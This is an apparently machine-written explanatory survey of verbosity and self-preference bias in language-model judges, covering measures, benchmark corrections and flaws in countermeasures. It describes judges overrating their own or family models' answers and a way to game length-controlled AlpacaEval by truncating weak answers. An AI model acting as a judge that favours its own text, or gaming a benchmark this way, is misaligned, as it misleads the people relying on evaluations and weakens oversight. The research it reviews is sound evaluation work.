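# Reducing verbosity and self-preference bias in language-model judges

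## How language-model judges come to favour length and their own text

A language-model judge is a language model that scores or compares answers to a question. The answers usually come from other language models, called candidates. Developers turned to judges because human graders are slow and expensive. Saito, Wataoka and colleagues (2023), in *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models*, paid about five cents per comparison by OpenAI's GPT-4, a fifteenth of an earlier estimate for a human grader. The quality of the judge's verdicts also looked acceptable. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, measured human agreement, the share of cases in which the judge's verdict matches a human's. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with expert graders on 85% of first-turn votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%.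 With ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%.

Averages like these can hide systematic errors. Judges tend to favour longer answers and answers they wrote themselves, and these two errors have drawn most of the attention.

### What a judge receives and returns

Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, write the judging process as E ← P(x ⊕ C). The model P takes the material under evaluation, x, combined with a context C, usually a prompt template, and generates an evaluation E one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Because the model generates the evaluation by continuing a text, anything in that text can affect the evaluation.

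Suppose a user asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. One candidate answer is: "Ten minutes from when the water boils, then straight into cold water." A second answer gives the same instruction, repeats it in other words, and adds that eggs are a popular breakfast.

In pairwise comparison, the judge receives the question and two answers, labelled A and B, and either names the better one or declares a tie. Zheng and colleagues' template has the judge write a short explanation before its verdict. In the egg example, a tie or a win for the short answer is defensible, but a win for the long one is hard to justify.

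In direct scoring, the judge sees one answer and returns a number, say from 1 to 10. The short answer might get an 8 and the padded answer a 9 in separate calls. With many candidates, this takes fewer calls than comparing every pair, since ten candidates make 45 pairs. However, Zheng and colleagues warn that direct scoring can miss small differences and that its scores are likely to drift when the judge model changes.

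Rubric marking adds a written list of criteria. For the egg question, the criteria might be that the answer gives a time, states when to start timing, mentions cooling and avoids repetition. The short answer meets all four and the padded one meets three. A rubric can also be used within a pairwise comparison. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, had judges score answers from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and reasoning depth, then enter the winner in a separate field. That design doesn't require the winner to be the answer with the higher scores.

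Pairwise judges also react to the order of the answers. Zheng and colleagues generated two similar answers to each question by running GPT-3.5 twice, and showed each pair to the judge in both orders. GPT-4 gave a consistent verdict on 65% of pairs, GPT-3.5 on 46.2% and Anthropic's Claude-v1 on 23.8%. The usual remedy is the position swap, in which the judge sees every pair in both orders and an answer wins only if it is preferred both times. Otherwise the result is a tie. Some researchers instead average the judge's probabilities over the two orders. Swapping positions doesn't remove a preference for padding, so the padded egg answer can still win in both orders.

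Soumik reports that position bias has become negligible, at most 0.04 on a scale from −1 to 1, across five judges from 2024 and 2025. But that test used pairs of identical answers, which the 2023 judges tested by Zheng and colleagues also called a tie every time. Those earlier judges failed when the answers were close but different, so Soumik's result is a weak reason to stop swapping the order of the answers.

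### The preference for length

Verbosity bias is a preference for a longer answer when the extra length adds nothing of value. Zheng and colleagues built an early test of it from 23 model answers that contained a numbered list. They had GPT-4 rephrase each list without adding information, then put the rephrased items before the originals, so a list of five became a list of ten that made every point twice. A judge failed if it rated the padded version above the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each failed on 21 of the 23 answers (91.3%), while GPT-4 failed on 2 (8.7%). In one published example, GPT-3.5 praised the padded version of an answer about the central dogma of molecular biology as more detailed.

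The test is small and the padding is crude. Saito and colleagues studied ordinary answers instead. They first sampled 100 answers to each of three creative prompts from Vicuna-7b, a small open model, and had GPT-4 compare pairs of them in both orders. GPT-4 tended to prefer the longer answer, and almost always chose it when the gap in word count was large. This result alone is weak evidence of a bias towards length, because the longer answers may have been better.

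So they turned to HH-RLHF, a collection of human choices between pairs of assistant conversations, and took the human choice as the standard. Let Y be the answer the human chose, Y′ the one the judge chose, and S the longer of the two. Their measure is

verbosity bias = P(Y′ ≠ Y | S ≠ Y) − P(Y′ ≠ Y | S = Y)

This is the judge's error rate where the human preferred the shorter answer, minus its error rate where the human preferred the longer one. Zero means length makes no difference to the errors, and a positive value means the errors favour longer answers. GPT-4 scored 0.328 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.428. GPT-4 had failed about a tenth as often as GPT-3.5 on the padded lists, but its bias here was only about a quarter smaller. GPT-4 seems to have been good at spotting literal repetition, which is a narrower skill than ignoring length.

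The human raters in HH-RLHF also tended to prefer longer answers, and Saito and colleagues suggest that the judges may have acquired this preference from training data with the same tendency. They also point out that a preference for length is awkward to call a bias, since a grader should sometimes take length into account, such as when an answer is too short.

Newer judges vary considerably in how much they favour length. Soumik tested five on 50 pairs in which one version expanded the other to about 2.8 times its length and the two were meant to tie. The score is the share of verdicts for the longer version minus the share for the shorter. Meta's Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, Gemini 2.5 Flash +0.24 and GPT-4o −0.04, which is close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4 scored −0.12, but that is a net difference of only six verdicts in 50, which is weak evidence of a preference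 for shorter answers. All five could still recognise useful length, choosing the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time on 25 pairs that set a complete answer against a cut-off one.

Given the same content in Markdown and in plain prose, both Gemini models and Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the Markdown by 0.68 to 0.76 on the same kind of scale. Long answers in real use often have more headings and bullet points, so formatting may explain part of the apparent preference for length.

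### The preference for a judge's own text

Self-preference bias occurs when a judge rates its own answers more favourably than their quality warrants. Family preference occurs when a judge does the same for answers from other models in its family, such as when one of Alibaba's Qwen models overrates another's answers. Both definitions take quality into account because a strong model that ranks itself first may be right.

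In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found hints that some language-model judges favour their own text. GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when it judged itself than when humans judged it, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher. But both models also favoured some others, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the researchers concluded that they could not tell from their data whether the models were biased towards their own text.

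Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used a larger dataset of 33,000 dialogues from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. Their measure resembles the one for verbosity, with authorship in place of length. When humans preferred GPT-4's answer to a rival's, GPT-4 as judge agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases, or 0.945. When humans preferred the rival's answer, it agreed in only 118 of 278, or 0.425. The difference, 0.520, was the largest among eight judges, all from 2023 or earlier. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b, two open models, also showed a clear bias, while three weaker open models slightly underrated their own answers. Such a gap is hard to separate from real differences in quality.

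One proposal is that a judge favours its own text, even when nobody tells it who wrote what, because it recognises that text. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) tested this on news summaries in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*. The summaries were written by GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and humans, and covered 1,000 articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They asked each model which of two summaries was better and, separately, which was its own. Without special training, GPT-4 picked out its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy.

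The researchers then fine-tuned (further trained) GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Training on examples from 500 articles raised accuracy above 90%, and self-preference rose linearly with the models' ability to recognise their own summaries. Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, showed the same linear relationship. In another experiment, the researchers labelled each summary with its source, then swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred whichever summary was labelled as their own, even though the other model or a human had written it. The swap made no clear difference on CNN/DailyMail or for Llama 2.

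The Llama 2 results deserve little weight because that model reversed 89% of its preferences when the order of the summaries changed. Panickssery and colleagues describe their evidence as short of proof. They did not control for the quality of the summaries, and offer only an indirect argument that some of the models' preference for their own summaries was undeserved. For the same pairs of summaries, they added one model's confidence that its own summary was better to the other model's confidence in its own. The total would be exactly 1 if the two models agreed about quality, but the totals were higher.

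A third property that drives both recognition and preference could produce the same straight line, and Wataoka and colleagues have a candidate for it. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a model to predict. For a text of N tokens t₁ … t_N it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) )

where p is the probability that the model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A model that was certain of every token would have a perplexity of 1. If it gave each token a probability of one quarter, the perplexity would be 4. A model's own answers tend to score low, since it built them out of tokens that it found likely.

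Wataoka and colleagues sorted answer pairs by their difference in perplexity and counted how often the judge and the humans each chose the first answer. Four open judges (two sizes of Vicuna, Koala-13b and oasst-pythia-12b) favoured the more predictable answer more strongly than humans did. The researchers then separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that did not, and for these four judges the preference curves for the two groups nearly coincided. On this account, a judge favours its own text because that text is familiar to it, and it need not recognise the text as its own.

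The perplexity test left out GPT-4, which showed by far the strongest self-preference, because its perplexity values were unavailable. The team added several Llama models, up to Llama 3.1, and their judgments also varied with perplexity more than human judgments did. However, the data contained no human verdicts on those models' own answers. The explanation is therefore best supported for small open models from 2023.

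Both accounts may be partly true, since a model might recognise its own text by its low perplexity. But they suggest different remedies, and later experiments have tried to separate them. If recognition causes the bias, hiding the author should help. If familiarity causes it, hiding the author helps only as far as it makes the text less predictable, and similar training could largely explain why judges prefer text from their own model family. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) links family preference to token probabilities in this way. It suggests reserving one model family only for judging, but warns that overlapping training data may still carry the bias across families.

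### Rankings, training labels and corrections after the fact

AlpacaEval, a widely used ranking, has GPT-4 Turbo compare a candidate's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, also GPT-4 Turbo, and reports the candidate's win rate. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that a candidate could easily change this rate by varying the length of its answers. Telling the baseline model to be concise lowered its own win rate from 50% to 22.9%, while asking it for as much detail as possible raised the rate to 64.3%. Self-preference had less effect in their small check. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, as judges, all ranked five models in the same order, and Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large both ranked GPT-4 Turbo above themselves.

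Judges are used for labelling training data as well as for evaluation (*FairJudge*, 2026). In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, a judge picks the better of two answers, a reward model learns to score the chosen answer above the rejected one, and a language model then trains to earn high scores. If the judge favours longer answers, the language model can learn to be wordy. Saito and colleagues consider self-preference less of a worry here, because both answers typically come from the same model. Panickssery and colleagues are more concerned, because a reward model that favours models like itself gives weaker oversight, and repeated training on its own feedback could amplify the bias.

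There are two places to intervene. One can change the judge, through its instructions, the material it receives, its training or the company of other judges. Or one can leave the judge alone and correct its scores afterwards, as Dubois and colleagues do. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(candidate wins) = logistic( model term + φ · tanh(Δlength / sd) + instruction term )

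The model term stands for the candidate's general strength against the baseline, and the instruction term for how hard each task is. Δlength is the difference in length between the two answers, sd is its standard deviation, and φ is how strongly length sways the verdict for that candidate. The tanh function flattens out, so a very large difference counts for little more than a large one. Setting the length term to zero and recomputing gives the corrected win rate, which estimates how often the judge would have preferred the candidate had the answers been equally long.

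When a model was prompted to give concise or detailed answers, its AlpacaEval win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. Controlling for length narrowed that range to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the benchmark's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models, although a bootstrap test gave a p-value of 0.07 for that gain. One version of GPT-4 with short answers climbed 20 places.

The correction also created a new way to game the score. Someone could cut a candidate's weak answers to a few characters so that the regression would attribute the losses to length. In a test of this with GPT-4's answers, the win rate was 3.7% on the raw measure and 25.9% on the corrected one. A penalty that keeps φ small reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, which was still more than three times the raw rate.

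The method also doesn't correct individual verdicts. The judge still prefers the padded answer and writes an explanation in its favour. Dubois and colleagues suggest adding terms for other biases, including self-preference. With only one judge, however, a self-preference term would apply to every answer from one candidate and to no others, so the regression cannot separate favouritism from that candidate's strength without a second judge or human verdicts.

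## How to measure whether a countermeasure removes a bias

Telling a judge to ignore length will usually change its verdicts but may not improve them. Many long answers are long because they contain more, and a judge that stops choosing them has become worse. Similarly, a countermeasure against self-preference adds errors if it lowers the ranking of answers that deserved to win. A test therefore needs evidence of quality that doesn't come from the judge being tested.

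### Human agreement can rise while bias grows

Researchers often use a judge's agreement with humans as evidence that a countermeasure removes a bias. Agreement is a weak measure of bias because it counts all errors equally, whichever answer they favour.

A judge's agreement with humans can rise while its verbosity bias gets worse. Suppose humans preferred the longer answer in 60 of 100 pairs. A judge disagrees with them on 12 of those 60 pairs and on 16 of the other 40, so its agreement is 72%. Saito and colleagues measure verbosity bias as the difference between the two error rates, which here is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. After a change to its prompt, the judge disagrees on 3 of the 60 and 20 of the 40. Its agreement rises to 77%, but its bias also rises, to 0.50 − 0.05 = 0.45. The judge now picks the longer answer more often, which raises agreement because humans preferred the longer answer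 in most pairs.

Real judges also show that agreement with humans can be a poor guide to bias. Soumik compared judges with human votes on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of test questions with human preferences between answers. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B, both from 2024, each agreed with the humans 65.0% of the time, but GPT-4o was almost neutral about padding, while Llama favoured it more than any other judge in the study. A prompt that combined a rubric, step-by-step reasoning and a position swap raised agreement for Claude Sonnet 4, from 2025, by 11.5 points. The model's preference for Markdown over plain prose went from 0.68 to 0.73, a rise small enough to be noise, but the gain in agreement clearly did not come from reducing that preference.

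Agreement also depends on the ties that a position swap produces. On MT-Bench, where a tie can be the right verdict, swapping raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement from 63.5% to 68.2%. On LLMBar, which pairs a clearly better answer with a superficially appealing one, swapping lowered GPT-4o's agreement from 73.4% to 62.3%. We can't tell from either change whether the judge became less biased.

### Padded answers and cut-off answers

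For length, a researcher can manufacture pairs in which the extra words are worthless. Soumik's 50 padded pairs, which Gemini 2.5 Flash made by expanding existing answers, are of this kind. In symbols, the score is

b = P(prefers longer) − P(prefers shorter)

The correct verdict on every pair is a tie, so any overall preference for longer or shorter answers counts as bias. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge chooses the longer answer minus the share on which it chooses the shorter, and it runs from −1 to 1. A judge that chooses the longer answer on 30 pairs and the shorter on 8, with 12 ties, scores 0.60 − 0.16 = +0.44. Keeping the sign matters because an instruction could push a judge from favouring long answers to favouring short ones.

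A score near zero is ambiguous, since a judge that tosses a coin gets it as well as a judge that always declares a tie. A score below zero might mean that the judge penalises filler, or that it penalises length of any kind. The control for this is Soumik's 25 cut-off pairs, in which one answer is cut to about 40% of its length and the full one really is better. The two tests together separate several kinds of judge:

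| What drives the verdict | Padded pairs | Cut-off pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Length, whatever the content | b well above 0 | almost always picks the full answer |
| Content | b at or below 0 | almost always picks the full answer |
| Neither length nor content | b near 0 | picks the full answer about half the time |
| Brevity, whatever the content | b well below 0 | often picks the cut-off answer |

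The last row shows the pattern to look for after applying a countermeasure. A judge that has only learned to prefer short answers may seem unbiased on the padded pairs, but it will start to fail on the cut-off ones.

The score has to be based on which answer is actually longer, not on its slot, because the longer answer was in slot A in 34 of Soumik's 50 padded pairs and in slot B in the other 16. An earlier version of the analysis confused length with slot, and the published paper still contains the claim that all the judges prefer conciseness, which its corrected figures contradict. Even with the correct matching, a judge that always chose the first answer would score (34 − 16)/50 = +0.36, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's +0.40. Showing every pair in both orders removes this problem.

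Fifty pairs are also too few to detect small changes in b. With no ties, the margin of error is about ±0.25, so a fall from +0.44 to +0.30 could be chance. One of the five judges wrote the padding, so the Gemini judges may prefer it partly because it came from their own model family. The cut-off pairs are so easy for all five judges that this control could miss some harm from a countermeasure. Answers missing just one useful detail would make a more sensitive test.

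### Self-preference on questions with a right answer

Nobody can add authorship to a text in the way that one can add padding, so tests of self-preference have to deal with real differences in quality. The most direct way is to use questions with checkable answers. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven open judges from 2024, all Qwen2.5, Llama 3 or Gemma 2 models, compared their own answers with those of the same seven candidates, in both orders. The researchers then looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct and computed two ratios, each averaged over the seven candidates:

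legitimate ratio = (judge chose its own answer and it was correct) / (judge chose its own answer)

harmful propensity = (judge chose its own answer and it was wrong) / (judge's own answer was wrong)

On MATH500, the largest Qwen2.5 model (72B) had a legitimate ratio of 96.57% and a harmful propensity of 86%. Both can be high because they have different denominators. Suppose a model's answer is the correct one in 190 of 200 pairs and the wrong one in the other 10, and the model chooses its own answer in 185 of the 190 and 8 of the 10. Its legitimate ratio is 185/193, or 96%, and its harmful propensity is 8/10, or 80%. On the mathematics and multiple-choice questions, stronger models generally made fewer mistakes but were more likely to prefer the ones they made.

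The harmful propensity counts the verdicts that a countermeasure should change. It should not be the only measure, since a judge told to distrust its own work could lower it by rejecting its correct answers as well as its wrong ones. Chen and colleagues found that the harmful propensity fell when judges wrote a chain of thought before the verdict, and fell further in models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which produce much longer reasoning.

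There is a serious problem with this measure, however. A model that got a problem wrong is likely to misjudge other answers to that problem, whoever wrote them. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, controlled for this by taking a question that the judge had answered wrongly and replacing the judge's answer with another model's wrong answer. The rival's correct answer stayed the same. Their measure is the difference

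Δ = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks the other model's wrong answer)

averaged over questions. If the judge is merely confused by the question, both probabilities are high and Δ is near zero.

The team applied this control to four earlier experiments, with 16 judges ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Llama 4 Scout (2025). On average, it accounted for 89.6% of the self-preference those experiments had measured, and only 51% of the results remained statistically significant. On a reading-comprehension test, measured self-preference fell from 35.3% to 6.5% for Llama 4 Scout and from 33.5% to −7.6% for Llama 3.1-8B. With the control in place, the team found only limited evidence that a chain of thought reduces self-preference. The improvement that Chen and colleagues saw may therefore have come mostly from judges becoming better at spotting wrong answers, regardless of their source.

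The control isn't perfect, because two wrong answers can differ in how convincing they are. A judge is also likely to repeat its own wrong answer to a mathematics problem while judging, so any remaining preference for its own answers could reflect a repeated mistake as well as favouritism. Even so, without such a control, a countermeasure can appear to reduce self-preference when it has only made the judge more competent, which is useful but a different result.

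### Self-preference in open-ended answers

Language-model judges mostly grade answers that nobody can mark right or wrong. In place of an answer key, researchers have tried the verdicts of other models, pairs of answers chosen to be about equally good, and human scores.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, a different team from the one that used mathematics problems, rely on other models, which they call gold judges. Let δ be the quality of the judge's answer minus that of a rival's, and b the judge's bias towards its own text. With σ as the logistic function, the judge picks its own answer with probability σ(δ + b), while an unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). The DBG score (for "difference between the biased judge and the gold judge") is

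DBG = average of [ σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) ]

The self-preference score is the win rate that the judge gives its own answers minus the win rate that the gold judges give the same answers. The gold judges were GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, all from 2024.

In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3% against those of Llama 3.1-70B. The gold judges gave Qwen 54.5%, so its DBG score is −2.2 points. Llama, judging the same pairs, gave itself 50%, but the gold judges gave it only 45.5%, so its score is +4.5. By this measure Llama is the more partial judge, although Qwen gave itself the higher win rate.

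The method depends on the gold judges. They agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs, and the overall win rates were close (66% against 63%), so they are more reliable on averages than on single verdicts. If all three favor a certain style, they will overrate answers in that style, and the score will understate the self-preference of models that write that way.

The DBG score also shrinks when the two candidates are far apart in quality. A bias of b = 0.5 adds 12 percentage points to the judge's own win rate if the answers are equally good (δ = 0), but less than 2 points if δ = 3. A test should therefore use the same pair of candidates before and after the countermeasure is applied.

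A weak judge can get a high DBG score without favouring its own answers. Against Llama 3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B had a DBG score of 41.7 points and the 14B version had 2.1. Chen and colleagues concluded from this that larger models are less biased. But a judge that picks at random gives its own answers a 50% win rate, so if the gold judges give them 8%, its DBG score is 42 points.

Roytburg and colleagues reanalysed the data from these experiments with their control. Without the control, the probability that a Qwen2.5 judge picked its own inferior answer fell with size, from 49.8% for the 0.5B model to 22.3% for the 32B model. With the control, self-preference was −0.2% for the 0.5B model and rose to 4.9% at 7B, 9.2% at 14B and 11.9% at 32B. Apparently, the smallest models couldn't tell the answers apart, and the larger ones were biased.

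#### Pairs of near-equal quality

If two answers are equally good, a judge has no good reason to prefer its own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, collected answers from 20 models to 100 questions. GPT-5-Chat and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both from 2025, scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then judged pairs containing its own answer, in both orders. The measure is

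β = P(picks its own answer in both orders) − P(picks a designated outside answer in both orders)

where the second probability comes from near-equal pairs written entirely by other models. As a check on competence, each judge also saw 100 pairs whose scores differed by at least 2.5 points. Seven of the 20 picked the better answer less than 80% of the time, and the researchers set their results aside as unreliable.

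The scores ranged from +0.307 for Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat to −0.229 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which mostly preferred other models' answers to its own. Eight judges had positive scores, nine had negative ones and three were near zero. All 20 date from 2024 or 2025.

The pairs may not have been truly equal in quality. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points when they rated the same answer, which is twice the permitted gap. Human experts who grouped 1,000 deliberately difficult answers by quality agreed with the equal-or-unequal labels on 79.8% of pairs, which supports the labels in general but not in every case.

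The baseline also removes less than the researchers intend. They want it to cancel a judge's general preference for a certain style or length, but each pair of outside answers enters the baseline twice, once with each answer as the designated one. If the judge consistently prefers one answer, exactly one of the two entries counts, whatever the reason for the preference. The baseline is therefore half the share of outside pairs on which the judge is consistent. It corrects for inconsistent verdicts, but a judge that prefers long answers and also writes them will still appear to favour itself.

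#### Regression on human scores

Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human scores and separate the influences on a judge's score with a regression:

judge's score = α + δⱼ + βⱼ · (human score) + γⱼ · (own answer) + λ · (same family) + η + error

"Own answer" is 1 if judge j wrote the answer and 0 otherwise, and "same family" is 1 if another model from the judge's family wrote it. δⱼ accounts for how generously the judge scores all answers, βⱼ for how closely it follows the human scores, and η for differences between criteria such as helpfulness and conciseness. After accounting for these, γⱼ measures self-preference and λ measures family preference. If βⱼ is 0.8, γⱼ is 0.25 and the other terms are zero, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and another model's answer 0.40 when humans score both at 0.5.

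Nine models produced 5,364 answers, and three trained annotators and the same nine models scored each one. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their families. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most scores fell between 0.90 and 1.0, but that is about the difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and GPT-4o's scores. These models all date from 2023 and 2024.

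The team also added answer length to the regression. Judges gave longer answers higher scores, but this association almost disappeared once the regression included the human scores. In this dataset, the judges' apparent preference for longer answers largely matched the humans' preference. We can't tell from the regression whether the extra length was useful or the humans shared the bias.

Human scores are noisy. If a model's answers really are better but the human scores capture only part of the difference, the regression attributes the rest to γⱼ, which then overstates favouritism. The method also assumes that humans and judges share their other biases. A judge that likes long answers more than humans do, but writes short ones, could favour itself and still get a γⱼ of zero.

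### Comparing judges on the same candidate

Family preference raises the same problem of quality, and one recent experiment shows how much the choice of comparison matters. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four open model families from 2024: Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5. A judge from each family compared all six pairs of candidate families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for a total of 9,312 judgments. No judge saw its own answers, so the experiment isolates family preference from self-preference.

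A candidate scores 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss, and each score is averaged over the two orders. In a four-by-four table with judges as rows and candidates as columns, each cell P(j, c) is the average score that judge j gives candidate c. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620, and the Yi judge gave Yi 0.497.

An obvious way to measure family preference is to take a judge's row and subtract its average support for the other three families from its support for its own. Every row adds up to 2 because each comparison divides one unit of support. Qwen's score is therefore 0.620 − (2 − 0.620)/3 = +0.160, and Yi's is 0.497 − (2 − 0.497)/3 = −0.004. By this measure, Qwen looks heavily biased and Yi looks fair.

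The alternative is to read down a column and compare how different judges treat the same candidate. The Qwen judge gave Qwen 0.620, while the other three judges gave it 0.544 on average, a difference of 0.076. The Yi judge gave Yi 0.497, while the other judges averaged 0.421. That difference is also 0.076, so the two judges favoured their own families by the same amount.

The reason for the discrepancy becomes clear if one splits each cell into parts:

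P(j, c) = 0.5 + b_c + γ_jc

Here b_c is the general strength of candidate c, and γ_jc is the extra support it gets from judge j. The b terms sum to zero over the four candidates, and the γ terms sum to zero in every row and column. There is no term for how generous a judge is, because every judge gives the same total.

Take a family f. Its own judge gives it 0.5 + b_f + γ_ff. Along that judge's row, the other three b terms must add up to −b_f and the other three γ terms to −γ_ff, so the other cells average 0.5 − (b_f + γ_ff)/3. Subtracting gives

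row comparison = (4/3)(b_f + γ_ff)

Down the column, the candidate's strength b_f is the same in every cell, and the other three judges average 0.5 + b_f − γ_ff/3. Here subtracting gives

column comparison = (4/3) γ_ff

The candidate's strength thus affects the row comparison but not the column comparison. Strength raises Qwen's row score by 0.084 and lowers Yi's by 0.080, which accounts for the whole difference between the two scores. Across the four families, the row scores correlated at 0.95 with the candidates' ability, so they were mostly a ranking of the candidates by ability. The column comparison was also positive for Gemma (+0.084) and Llama (+0.034), and it averaged 0.067 over all four families (95% confidence interval 0.053 to 0.084).

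Comparing judges on the same candidate also cancels any bias that all the judges share. If every judge scores long answers higher, a wordy candidate gains in all four cells of its column, and the difference between the judges stays the same. The comparison would not remove a bias specific to one family's judge.

The researchers also asked three people to compare 400 pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them. They excluded one annotator under quality rules set in advance, and the other two agreed on 266 pairs. Adding the human verdict to a regression should have shrunk the family effect if the judges had favoured their own families' answers only because they were better. On the pairs with usable data, the family coefficient changed little, from 0.370 to 0.382. Because the two annotators disagreed so often, this check could miss smaller differences in quality.

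The text's familiarity explains more of the effect. Judges gave tokens in their own family's answers about twice the probability they gave tokens in other families' answers (a perplexity of roughly 2 against 4). Adding this likelihood to the regression cut the family coefficient by 61%, from 0.299 to 0.116. This fits Wataoka and colleagues' account of self-preference and extends it to family preference. But Awuni and colleagues don't treat the 61% as a causal share, because something else could make an answer both easier to predict and more attractive to the judge. They suggest testing for a causal effect directly by varying an answer's predictability while holding its quality fixed.

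Inconsistent verdicts make family preference harder to measure. Reversing the order of the answers changed the winner in 55.4% of cases, and in 78.8% for the Gemma judge. These pairs are counted as ties and add nothing to the family score. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the average family preference was 0.211, about three times the main figure, although this subset contains different proportions of judges and pairs. A countermeasure could therefore raise the measured preference by making a judge more consistent, or appear to remove it by making the judge less consistent, without changing the underlying preference. Any before-and-after comparison should report the reversal rate alongside the bias score.

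### Three kinds of shifted bias

Even a sound measure can miss a countermeasure's side effects if it covers only one bias or one candidate. A shifted bias, which a countermeasure has moved instead of removed, comes in three kinds.

*The sign reverses.* A judge that favoured long answers begins to favour short ones, or a judge that overrated its own answers begins to underrate them. Percentage reductions hide this, because a change from +0.10 to −0.10 counts as a 200% reduction if the sign is included and 0% if it is ignored. Averages over several judges hide it too, because positive and negative scores cancel. The risk is greatest when the same prompt is used for many judges. On Yang and colleagues' scale, lowering every judge's score by 0.15 would leave Google's Gemma 3 27B almost exactly neutral but move Claude Sonnet 4.5 from −0.229 to −0.379.

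A countermeasure aimed at one bias can increase another. An instruction to ignore length might lead a judge to rely more on formatting or on the order of the answers. In Soumik's tests, position swaps, which weren't designed to affect length bias, changed some judges' length scores by as much as 0.16. To detect such effects, a test must measure several biases before and after the change, using pairs built separately for each bias.

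*Another model benefits.* In pairwise comparison, support taken from one candidate must go to another. Suppose a new prompt lowers the Qwen judge's support for Qwen from 0.620 to 0.544, the average that the other judges gave it. The judge then has no family preference by the column comparison. But its row still adds up to 2, so the other three candidates have gained 0.076 between them. If all of that went to Llama, the judge would favour Llama more than before, and someone who looked only at the Qwen figure would call the countermeasure a success. Replacing a judge with one from another family carries the same risk, because the new judge may also favour one of the candidates.

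## Telling the judge to ignore length

The easiest countermeasure to verbosity bias is to add an instruction to the judge's prompt. The pairwise template that Zheng and colleagues published with MT-Bench in 2023 includes the sentence "Do not allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation." *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) similarly recommends telling the judge to penalise unnecessary length and to focus on the quality of the information rather than its quantity.

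The two wordings should produce different verdicts. A judge told not to let length influence its verdict should roughly tie the padded egg answer with the short one, while a judge told to penalise unnecessary length should prefer the short one.

The MT-Bench template also undermines its own instruction about length. A few lines earlier, it tells the judge to consider "depth" and "level of detail", which longer answers usually seem to have more of. In the published example of a padded list, Claude-v1's judgment mentioned the repetition but treated it as depth. It preferred the padded answer for its "more in-depth and detailed explanation", which it attributed to "briefly rephrasing and elaborating".

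Zheng and colleagues' other templates differ on this point. The one for mathematics and reasoning keeps the sentence about length, and its only criteria are correctness and helpfulness. The one for direct scoring includes depth and detail among its criteria but has no warning about length, so anyone who uses it unchanged is rewarding detail without guarding against length bias.

There is little direct evidence on whether the sentence works, and published comparisons of the same judge with and without it are hard to find. The padded-list test presumably used the pairwise template, since that was the default. If so, Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 nearly always preferred the padded answer despite the instruction. GPT-4 rarely did, but Zheng and colleagues did not repeat the test without the sentence, so we can't tell whether it helped. Soumik compared nine strategies, but none was a length instruction.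 The closest thing to a controlled test is an experiment with a broader set of rules.

### The LLMBar rules

*Evaluating Large Language Models at Evaluating Instruction Following* (Zeng, Yu and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLMBar, a set of 419 answer pairs in which one answer follows the instruction and the other doesn't. The researchers took 100 pairs from existing preference data and edited them until one answer was objectively better. The other 319 are adversarial, meaning the wrong answer tends to look better. For most of these, the researchers found or generated an instruction similar to the original and used an answer to that instruction as the wrong answer. They also threw out candidate pairs that GPT-3.5 mostly judged correctly. On a sample of 80 pairs, two experts agreed 94% of the time.

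Several of the adversarial pairs contain a short correct answer and a long wrong one. One question asks what happened in Catalonia on October 1, 2017. The correct answer says in one sentence that there was an independence referendum. The wrong answer is a paragraph about Catalonia's culture, economy and independence movement that never mentions the vote. Another question asks for the surface area of a cube with sides of length 4. One answer is "96" and the other explains the general formula.

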